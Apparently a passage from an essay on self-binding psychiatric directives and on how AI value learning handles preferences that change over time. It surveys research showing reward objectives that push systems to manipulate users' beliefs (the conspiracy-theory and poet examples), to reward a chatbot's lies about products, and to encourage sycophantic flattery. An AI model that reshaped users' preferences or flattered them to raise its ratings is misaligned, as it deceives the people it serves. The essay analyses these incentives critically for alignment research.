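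*Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (2021), by Tania Gergel and colleagues, reports on an online survey in Britain. 932 people who reported having a bipolar diagnosis completed the questionnaire, and 565 of them explained their views on self-binding directives in writing.

| View | Number | Share of the 565 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 | 82% |
| Ambivalent | 37 | 7% |
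| Against | 65 | 12% |

Of the 463 in favour, 411 (89 per cent) said their main reason was that their thinking and behaviour become distorted when they are ill. The ambivalent group worried mostly about how such directives would work in practice. Some opponents of the directives shared this worry. Others thought their wishes during an episode were still valid, or that the directives might violate their human rights.

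The people who chose to explain their answers may have been keener on the idea than the rest. But even if everyone who gave no explanation was against it, the 463 supporters would still be half of those who completed the survey. A greater weakness is that most were judging an idea, not reporting what it was like when doctors overrode their refusal. The result supports offering self-binding directives to people who want them, but gives no reason to impose such treatment on the 65 who were against it.

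*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness* (2022), by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues, reports a French trial of a related kind of document. The researchers randomly assigned 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder either to usual care or to a group in which someone who had experienced mental illness offered to help them write a directive. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others. Planning ahead may therefore reduce the need for force, but the trial did not test whether people benefit when doctors follow an old request over a present refusal.

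The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, recognises self-binding directives, though a court must authorise the treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 provides for "advance choice documents", in which people can record what they would want during a future episode, and health services will have to help them write one. Doctors will have to consider these wishes, but the document can't give them extra powers to detain the patient.

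Self-binding directives become harder to justify when a person approves of being treated after some episodes but not others. Suppose Ben thanks his doctors after each of the first two episodes, but after the third he says, while well, that they should have left him alone. The directive he wrote before the first episode no longer settles what he wants, and his doctors should ask him to write a new one before he becomes ill again.

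## Value learning when preferences change

Like Ben's doctors, an AI system that learns what people want will have to deal with people who change their minds. Its designers have usually decided in advance which of a person's changing preferences it will serve, often without realizing it.

### How one reward function comes to represent a person

A value-learning system infers what a person wants from her behaviour or feedback and represents the result as a reward function. Designers then train the system to maximise its total reward over all steps. The reward for each step is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the situation at that step, *a* is the system's action and *s*′ is the situation that follows. This formula has no term for when the person wanted what *R* rewards.

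To infer *R* from someone's choices, designers need an assumption about how choices reflect preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, "Boltzmann rationality". Under this assumption, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected value to the person and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. If *β* is 1 and she values a salad one unit more than a burger, she will pick the salad about 73 per cent of the time when choosing between the two.

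Suppose a woman picks the salad at twenty lunches in January and the burger at twenty lunches in June. If designers fit one reward function to all forty choices, it will give both meals the same value, as if she had no preference between them, though she had one in both months. If they use only the January data, the system will serve the woman she was in January, and if they use only the most recent data, it will serve the woman she was in June. When designers choose which data to use, they also decide whose preferences count.

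The same problem affects methods that train a system directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward function. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises both kinds of method for relying on snapshots of people's preferences.

### A model in which the person changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proposes a model that makes the choice explicit, and researchers have since built on it. The paper begins with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A system with one fixed reward function for Alice cannot represent the conflict.

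The model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, which are situations in the outside world;
- a set of actions *A* that the system can take;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where each state θ covers everything in the person that affects her judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next *s* and θ, given the present ones and the system's action;
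- a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transition rule lets the system's actions change the person as well as the world. The family of reward functions lets present Alice and future Alice score the same event differently.

We write *R*(θ, *t*) for the score the person would give to step *t* if she were in state θ. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon *h* is the number of steps over which the system adds up scores. *EU*(θ, π) is the total score the person in state θ would expect to give to everything that happens under π.

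A situation is normatively ambiguous if the person's possible selves disagree about which policy is best. In symbols, no policy π satisfies *EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, π′) for every alternative π′ and every θ the person could reach. Alice's situation is ambiguous if her health-conscious self thinks the assistant should always refuse fast food and her later self thinks it should always order it.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with inaction, π₀. A policy influences the person if it changes how she is likely to develop:

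*P*(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₕ₋₁; π) ≠ *P*(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₕ₋₁; π₀)

An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. This definition is deliberately broad and covers good teaching, manipulation and unintended side effects.

Even if a single reward function took the person's cognitive state as one of its inputs, the designers would still have to decide which state to put in when judging a given step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, it is always possible to rewrite the problem with one fixed reward function. Designers can therefore express any answer with a fixed reward function, but they need some other basis for choosing that answer.

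### A system that gains by changing its user

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. Bob's two selves score the system's actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
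| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even if he comes to believe it, while Conspiracist Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's approval at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob is judging it, but each later one scores 100. Over *h* steps, always showing them totals −100 + 100(*h* − 1), or 100*h* − 200, and doing nothing totals 10*h*. With two steps, these totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three, they are 100 and 30, so it converts him. With ten, they are 800 and 100.

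Objecting more strongly would not reliably protect ordinary Bob. If he scored the first conspiracy theory at −10,000, the system would need a much longer horizon before converting him became worthwhile. But if he may adjust his scores to get his way, so may conspiracist Bob, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

A shorter horizon prevents this kind of influence but can encourage other kinds. Clickbait briefly raises a reader's interest, then leaves her disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may predict the disillusionment and avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a system with a longer horizon might also learn to make people addicted.

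They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and no way to return to the first state. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up momentary approval will change her whenever its horizon is long enough, even if her first self's objections delay the change.

Most of us would side with ordinary Bob, but we can't justify that from the numbers alone. In a second example with the same structure, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and lying on the sofa, to exercise. Tired Diana hates being nudged. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energetic Diana. If both judgments are right, no rule that uses only the scores and the transition probabilities can give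 the right answer in both cases.

The model probably leaves out what distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. But these facts matter for reasons other than how strongly Bob and Diana want things. A preference-satisfaction theorist had the same difficulty with the Russian nobleman, whose socialism seemed to count for more because it was the better ideal.

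### A wish that turns sour once the system grants it

The second main example adapts a case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

A system that serves Derek's initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there. From then on, he will score his life at −10 per step, or −100 after ten steps, but the system will keep recording success because it still uses the scores he gave when he wanted to be a poet. Unlike Parfit's former poet, who simply lost his ambition, Derek loses his because the system helped him achieve it.

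The example shows that a system can have reason to manipulate a person even if it is designed only to satisfy his initial preferences. Such a system seems to have no reason to alter what he wants later, but sometimes the only way to achieve what he wanted at the start is to make him stop wanting it.

In another of their cases, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. His score rises from −1 to a perfect 0 by his original standard, but the same two units score −5 by his new, anxious standard.

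### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system. In the table, θ₀ is the person's initial state, θₜ is her state at step *t*, θₕ is her final state and θᵖ is the state whose preferences the designer treats as the right standard. Σ is the sum over all steps, and each system maximises the expected value of its sum. The last two columns give the best policy under each objective, assuming Bob starts out ordinary and the horizon is longer than two steps.

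| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ *R*(θₕ, *t*) | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial | Σ *R*(θ₀, *t*) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ *P*(θₜ = θ; π₀) × *R*(θ, *t*), summed over θ as well | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
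| Constrained real-time | Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | *R*(θₜ, *t*) at each step, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Σ *R*(θᵖ, *t*) | Depends on θᵖ | Depends on θᵖ |
| ParetoUD | No sum; *EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, π₀) for every θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

**Real-time reward** scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is also the appeal of Hare's rule. Recommender systems approximate it when designers train them to maximise clicks over time, since each click expresses what the user wants then. The objective favours converting Bob, and it can also favour a change that every self opposes. Suppose a person's first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her second self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction.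 Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her in the first two steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

A defender could say that the second self is better off, so the change benefits her. That depends on whether we can compare the two selves' scores. Even if we can, the change is like Arneson's pill, which the person would refuse both before and after taking it.

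The case for **final reward** is that people often understand their choices better afterwards. But it gives their earlier selves no say. The system will convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because conspiracist Bob will score that step at 100, whereas ordinary Bob would have scored inaction at only 10. In Derek's case, the best policy by this measure is to make him a poet and stop encouraging him at the end, apparently so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the years he disliked.

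Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, resembles this objective. People compare complete responses after reading them, and the system learns to produce what they rate highly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, because a response can earn a higher rating by changing the reader's mood or opinions as well as by being useful.

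**Initial reward** seems to respect what the person asked for. It is close to Parfit's Present-aim Theory. A designer uses something like it if she learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system on them. Apart from Derek's problem, it can lock people into their initial preferences. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a man with unhealthy habits of thought might keep encouraging those habits after he would otherwise have begun to question them. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and later recovered by chance, the system would try to convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because a man who is locked in will say he wants to stay as he is.

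*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the related worry that personal agents which remember their users may acquire a hidden incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. Holding someone to her current values may also prevent the experiences through which values often change.

**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step as the person would have judged it if the system had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growth. But without the assistant, Derek would have stayed ambitious and written no poems. The objective scores each step by the judgment of that version of him, so the system still pushes him into poetry. The objective also treats life without the system as the standard, even when someone uses the system because she wants to change.

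**Constrained real-time reward** maximises momentary approval but forbids any policy that changes how the person would otherwise have developed. This prevents manipulation, but it also rules out most of what a good teacher or therapist does. In many of the examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

**Myopic reward** makes the system ignore the future, so it can't plan to increase its reward by changing people's preferences. The system still chooses clickbait, and it is less capable than one that plans ahead. Designers may also wrongly believe a system is myopic. If it picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and they keep retraining it on the results, it can learn the same behaviour as a system that plans over the whole session.

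**Privileged reward** uses the person's preferences in one state, such as when she is calm and fully informed, as the correct standard. The result is fine if the designer chooses the right state, but the objective provides no way to choose it. Informed preferences also have the problems we met with Clara and Ana, whose possible selves could all be well informed and still disagree. Such preferences are also hard to learn, because we can't tell from a person's behaviour alone which of her choices are mistakes and which express what she wants.

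### Why unanimity often leaves only inaction

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, gives every possible self a veto, so it doesn't have to choose one self to judge policies. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if each self the person could become thinks it at least as good as inaction. The system picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass this test, meaning that no other such policy is better for one self and worse for none.

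The test works well when the selves agree about what to avoid. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook she would prefer cooking, and as a teacher she would prefer teaching, but all her possible selves think remaining stuck is worst. ParetoUD then allows the system to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one, and it doesn't require comparing the strength of a cook's preferences with a teacher's.

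Ordinary Bob vetoes any policy that shows a conspiracy theory, because it is worse for him than inaction. Diana's tired self vetoes the personal trainer in the same way. Inaction always passes the test, because it can't be worse than itself. As the number of possible selves grows, at least one of them is more likely to object to any other policy.

Some of these vetoes are hard to defend. The test counts every state the person could reach under some policy, including states that only manipulation would produce. If conspiracist Bob would hate a system that taught him how vaccines work, he can veto the lessons even if the system will never turn Bob into a conspiracist. We could exclude such selves, but we would then need to know which of them are illegitimate, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that question.

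Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial because it would so often recommend doing nothing. That is too strong in general, since Taylor gets useful help, but it seems right for most of the cases where people worry about influence. Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and designers should aim to govern it. They would have a system improve a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments. Another requires that she not be too dissatisfied with how things went, by the standards she has at the end.

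The second limit brings back the weakness of final reward, because a system could satisfy it by changing her standards. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would help. But someone has to decide how much influence is too much, and the protection depends mostly on that decision. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes other recent proposals, including one that assesses how satisfied people are over a whole course of events. These proposals also need a rule for which self's satisfaction to record when a person's selves disagree.

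### Ana and the branch with nobody in it

We can apply three of Carroll and colleagues' objectives to Ana as an illustration, though the researchers don't discuss whether a person should live or die. As before, she gives this year +10. She now gives each of the five later years +3, but will give it −4 when it comes. Suppose also that at the end she will give each of the six years −4, wishing she had not lived through it.

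| Objective | Who judges | Score if Ana lives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Ana now | 10 + 15 = +25 |
| Real-time | Ana in each year | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Final | Ana at the end of year five | 6 × −4 = −24 |

Designers could arrive at any of these without meaning to take a position on Ana's life. They would get the first if they interviewed her today, the second if they asked her every year how she felt about being alive, and the third if they asked her once, at the end of her life.

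A real-time system would also have a third option. It could give Ana a drug like the one her doctor could offer, so that she scored each later year at +4. Its total would then rise to 10 + 20 = +30, and it would rank this above both her misery and her death.

To decide whether living is better than dying, each system also needs a score for the branch in which Ana dies. The model doesn't provide one, because its transition rule always leads from one cognitive state to another and so assumes there is a θ at every step. If Ana dies this year, there is no Ana in year three to score that year, and no final Ana to look back.

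We could add an artificial state, "dead", in which everything scores 0. Both systems would then score death above living, by 0 to −10 in the real-time system and 0 to −24 in the final system. We could instead let the last living Ana judge the years after her death. If she dies now, that is the present Ana, who wants to live. Suppose her wish to live is a dread of being dead, which she scores at −10 for this year and −3 for each later one. The final system would then score living slightly above dying, at −24 to −25. Ana's wishes are the same in both versions, which differ only in our convention for who judges the years after her death.

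ParetoUD has a different problem. It looks like the safest objective for a recommender system, but it is not safe when inaction lets someone die, because its results depend on what counts as doing nothing. If Ana will live unless somebody acts, her present self can veto killing her, which is the right result. But if she needs treatment to survive, doing nothing means withholding it. Ana at the end of year five would score the six years at −24, so she can veto the treatment that Ana is asking for today. Ben's present self can veto even a rescue that gives him one more month, since he would score that month at about −0.83.

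A proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also has a problem here. They worry that a system that earns rewards across many contexts will steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy, so they suggest building systems that have no preference between contexts. If a system also had no preference between a person's selves, it would have no reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if it had no preference between a future in which Ben is alive and one in which he isn't, it would have no reason to call for help.

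### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that because preferences change, satisfying them is the wrong goal for an AI system. They accept that a system could aim at informed preferences when someone is only learning what she likes. But people's values also change through drift, deliberate effort or upheaval, and the new values may be no better informed than the old ones. If the system then serves her current preferences, it may end up manipulating them. If it combines the preferences of all her selves, it needs something like Pettigrew's weights, and it treats her as a collection of moments although she has to live as one person.

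Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow norms that suit its role. A system with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand her options without trying to optimise her life. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to help her harm others. They think that the people a system affects should negotiate these standards.

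They argue that much current training already works like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. The people who rate a chatbot's responses usually judge them by standards for an assistant, namely whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, and not by what the raters want for themselves.

Under this proposal, the norms for Alice's assistant might require it to remind her once of what she said and then place her fast food order. A programme for people with eating disorders might instead make her wait a day, under norms she accepted when she joined. Both sets of norms seem reasonable, and they settle who has the authority to decide without anyone first having to know whether her earlier or current preference is right, add up her preferences, or work out what is best for her.

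But they still involve a choice between her selves. Under the first norm, the system obeys the later Alice after a short delay, while the second gives the earlier Alice some power over the later one. The role-based view moves this choice from the reward function into a rule that people can read and argue about, and that can differ between roles. That is an improvement, because a designer who trains a system on clicks may never realise that she has made a choice.

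An assistant that follows norms can also treat Ana and Ben differently without relying on the sum of their preferences. It could have one rule never to help end the life of someone who wants to live, whatever it predicts, and another to call for help when someone is in immediate danger of suicide. None of the eight objectives reliably protects both Ana and Ben. The real-time objective favours saving Ben, but if death scores 0, it also favours Ana's death. The initial objective protects Ana but lets Ben die.

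The proposal still has to separate acceptable influence from manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues could not do with their formal model. "Don't manipulate her" is a good norm, but a system can follow it only if it can tell manipulation from honest persuasion. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which also calls for assistants that work with people's deeper values, lists how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

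Training can also reintroduce the earlier problem. If developers teach a system to follow norms by rewarding it when raters approve, the system is again maximising a reward function, and it may learn to influence the raters. The training would then reward whatever looks like compliance, whether or not the system follows the norms the developers intended.

Negotiation helps most where people already roughly agree. Few would object to the rule that protects Ana, but Belgium's governing parties can't agree on whether doctors should follow a directive like Rupina's when the patient resists. An assistant helping to care for such a patient would need a norm on this point. Nearly everyone negotiating it will be a competent adult, who can more easily imagine writing the directive than being the frightened patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically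 agree on, which might represent that patient. But we would then have to decide whether to imagine her as she is now or as she was when she could still negotiate.

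## Whether people later endorse what they wanted from AI systems

The objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared differ mainly in which of a person's preferences over time they use to judge what a system does. Other researchers have begun to measure how much this matters in practice by asking people the same question more than once, or by asking them to judge an AI system's help again once they know how things turned out.

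### How much answers vary anyway

People sometimes give different answers to the same question for no good reason, so a changed answer is not always a better one. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often in dilemmas with more considerations on each side.

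Suppose someone randomly departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time. If we ask her twice, her answers will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even if her view never changes. A single follow-up question can therefore make people look much more changeable than they are.

Some of the changes seemed systematic, because many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been getting tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. An AI system should follow their later answers if they had worked out what they cared about, but their earlier ones if they were tired.

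Unstable answers also made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points.

People can also be wrong about their current preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people who handle email at work pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have an AI system draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the other person and whether they were routine. In a survey straight after the 750 comparisons, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor on average. But their choices depended mostly on effort, and urgency had almost no effect.

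A rule based on what people said was important predicted 57.7 per cent of their choices, a rule that gave all four factors equal weight predicted 58.9 per cent, and a rule based on how they had chosen predicted 61.3 per cent. The differences are small. Participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency. The study couldn't measure regret, since nobody received a draft. But the results suggest that we shouldn't rely entirely on people's explanations of what they want, whether given before or after using a system.

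### Noticing that a preference has changed

A system can't choose between a person's earlier and later preferences if it doesn't notice the change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such changes, using 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of invented conversations. In one example, a woman who used to enjoy Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but doesn't say so. The model must choose the reply that suits her now from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually matches the earlier preference.

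Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8 per cent correct, while random guessing would get 20 per cent. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated option 29.2 per cent of the time on average, a fairly small bias towards old preferences given that evenly spread errors would produce 25 per cent. The models also did badly when preferences had not changed, averaging 27.9 per cent correct, against 25.1 per cent for changed preferences. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

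Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 28.5 and 63.5 per cent of a sample of 200 questions correctly. They did no better when given only the relevant conversations, scoring 27 and 58 per cent. But when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference, the scores rose to 49 and 69 per cent. This suggests that an assistant would often do better to ask a user what she wants than to infer it from her history.

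Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a two-point threshold, the figure is 46 per cent. These estimates leave out people whose plans fell through, so we can't tell how many ratings would have changed without the event. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, an assistant that assumed every new experience had transformed its user's preferences would often be wrong.

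### Judging advice after learning the outcome

People usually rate a chatbot's response as soon as they read it, before they know whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much this matters in an online shopping experiment with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the products. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return what they bought.

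The researchers compared two versions of a small language model, one trained on feedback given right after each conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| How well the decision served the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

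Customers' first ratings of the chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot had given much worse advice. This is good evidence that feedback can be misleading when people don't yet know the outcome. But customers gave their second rating only minutes later, and their requirements stayed the same. They had learned more about the product, but there is no sign that what they wanted had changed.

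Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied a longer delay in everyday life. Eight people used a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It prompted them to rate some of their chatbot conversations, and to rate a conversation again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

Trust changed most clearly, falling in 32 conversations and rising in 8. The researchers score such changes as rises minus falls, divided by total changes, which gives (8 − 32)/40 = −0.6, where −1 would mean that every change was a fall. In one case, a participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy described by ChatGPT, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

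This is weak evidence of a general pattern. The result for trust had a *p*-value of 0.045, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the researchers tested five kinds of rating, and a simple correction for that would lower the cut-off to 0.01. The ratings also all came from eight people, and more than two-thirds of the conversations BITE captured were about homework.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had far more data but couldn't follow people over time. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for any that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, puts severe cases at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations.

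In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Yet some users later regretted following Claude's advice. People who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". According to the news site The Decoder, approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on such advice, except among those who had adopted false beliefs.

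The drop in approval is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and users who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. For false beliefs, the researchers could look for signs that a user had acted on the belief, and most of these users still believed it. They had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and might well have said in a follow-up survey that Claude had helped them, so waiting for a later judgement doesn't help if the person still can't see the mistake.

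### What simulated hindsight can correct

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. She values a suitable television at +1, an unsuitable one at −1 and buying nothing at 0. If the shop's chatbot lies and leaves her 90 per cent sure that a television is suitable, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. Training on her immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie. If she rates the chatbot after seeing the outcome, the lie scores −1 and the truth scores 0.

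Liang and colleagues express the difference with two expected values, which we can write in simplified form:

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*; *θ*)

hindsight value = Σ *q*(*s*) × *U*(*s*; *θ*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and *U* is how good the result would be for someone with preferences *θ*. The customer's belief that *s* is true after talking to the chatbot is *b*(*s*), and *q*(*s*) is the probability a separate world model assigns to *s*. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing *b*, but it can't change *q* if the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The chatbot then has no incentive to lie about the television, even if the world model is inaccurate.

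But both formulas use the same *θ*, so the method assumes the customer's preferences stay fixed. Suppose the chatbot persuades her that resolution doesn't matter, and she buys an ordinary television. She may be perfectly happy with it. The purchase would score +1 by her new preferences and −1 by her old ones, and knowing the outcome isn't enough to choose between them. We can use simulated outcomes to correct a false prediction about what she will get, but not to decide whether the chatbot was entitled to change what she wants.

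### How using AI changes later preferences

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI system changes whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants chose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people analysed, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

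Participants also rated the chatbot more highly if they had asked for one, although an automated assessment found its replies equally empathetic in both groups. So a later rating can reflect an earlier preference as well as the quality of the help.

A 28-day trial with OpenAI tested whether the shift lasts. Researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, other set topics or anything they liked. The analysis covered 981 of them. Before and after the trial, participants said separately whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, so they could choose both.

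| Topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group, a difference of 12.8 points. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the personal conversations changed what people wanted. But most participants still said they would choose a human, and the study didn't measure whom they turned to in daily life.

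The change might be learning. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot may find it more helpful than she expected, as Yu's diner might discover Burmese food. In the experiments, people who had wanted to talk to a person thought more highly of the chatbot's support afterwards. But in the month-long trial, participants were also more likely to prefer AI afterwards if ChatGPT had more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. We can't tell from the change in preference whether this was good support or flattery.

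This is a problem for any system that its users will judge later. If we asked the people in the personal group whether they were glad they had confided in ChatGPT, they would answer with preferences that ChatGPT had helped change.

### Reflective endorsement and repeated follow-up

Kanwal and Tran respond to this problem by asking both whether a person gets what she wants and how her preferences change. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and basic values, which can conflict. One of their conditions is that people should endorse, on reflection, the way their preferences develop, which resembles Bruckner's test for adaptive preferences.

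Suppose a woman gets used to taking her problems to a chatbot and gives every conversation five stars. Later, she may wish she still phoned her sister. Her ratings would suggest the chatbot was serving her well, but asking whether she endorses, on reflection, how it has changed her would reveal her regret. The same question would also pick up good influence, since she might be glad that the chatbot had made her more patient.

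However, the chatbot may shape her reflection too. If it has gradually convinced her that her sister is "toxic", she may sincerely endorse having stopped phoning her. Pettigrew's example of the gay man in a hostile religious community shows that the pressure that produces a preference can also lead someone to endorse it at every level. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including limits on manipulation and a requirement that preference changes be soundly based on facts. These conditions help if the chatbot has lied about the sister. But if it has only encouraged the woman to care more about peace and quiet than about family, we need to know whether that was manipulation before we can trust her endorsement.

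Gebreegziabher and colleagues give later judgements a smaller role. BITE records a user's first and second ratings and, if she agrees, some of her browsing in between. It doesn't treat either rating as correct, and it doesn't retrain the chatbot. Designers can then ask why a judgement changed, which is a better starting point than always following the latest answer.

If designers trained a chatbot to maximise the second rating, they would create a new incentive to influence users. The participant who repeated the outdated policy changed her rating because a colleague corrected her. A chatbot that discouraged her from checking its answers might have kept her trust and received a higher score. A longer delay would give her more chances to discover the mistake, but also give the chatbot more time to influence her.

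Asking people for a judgement can change it too. One BITE participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she became more critical of its feedback. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that the wording and order of questions affect the preferences people express. The surveys may have improved this participant's judgement, but because they influenced it, her second rating wasn't simply a delayed version of her first.

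Designers could partly protect later judgements by using evidence that the chatbot can't influence. They can check whether a television has 8K resolution or a policy is still in force. They can also compare people who use the system in different ways, as the month-long trial did with its personal and non-personal groups. But if only one group endorses a change, we don't know whether its members learned something valuable or merely came to like what they were used to.

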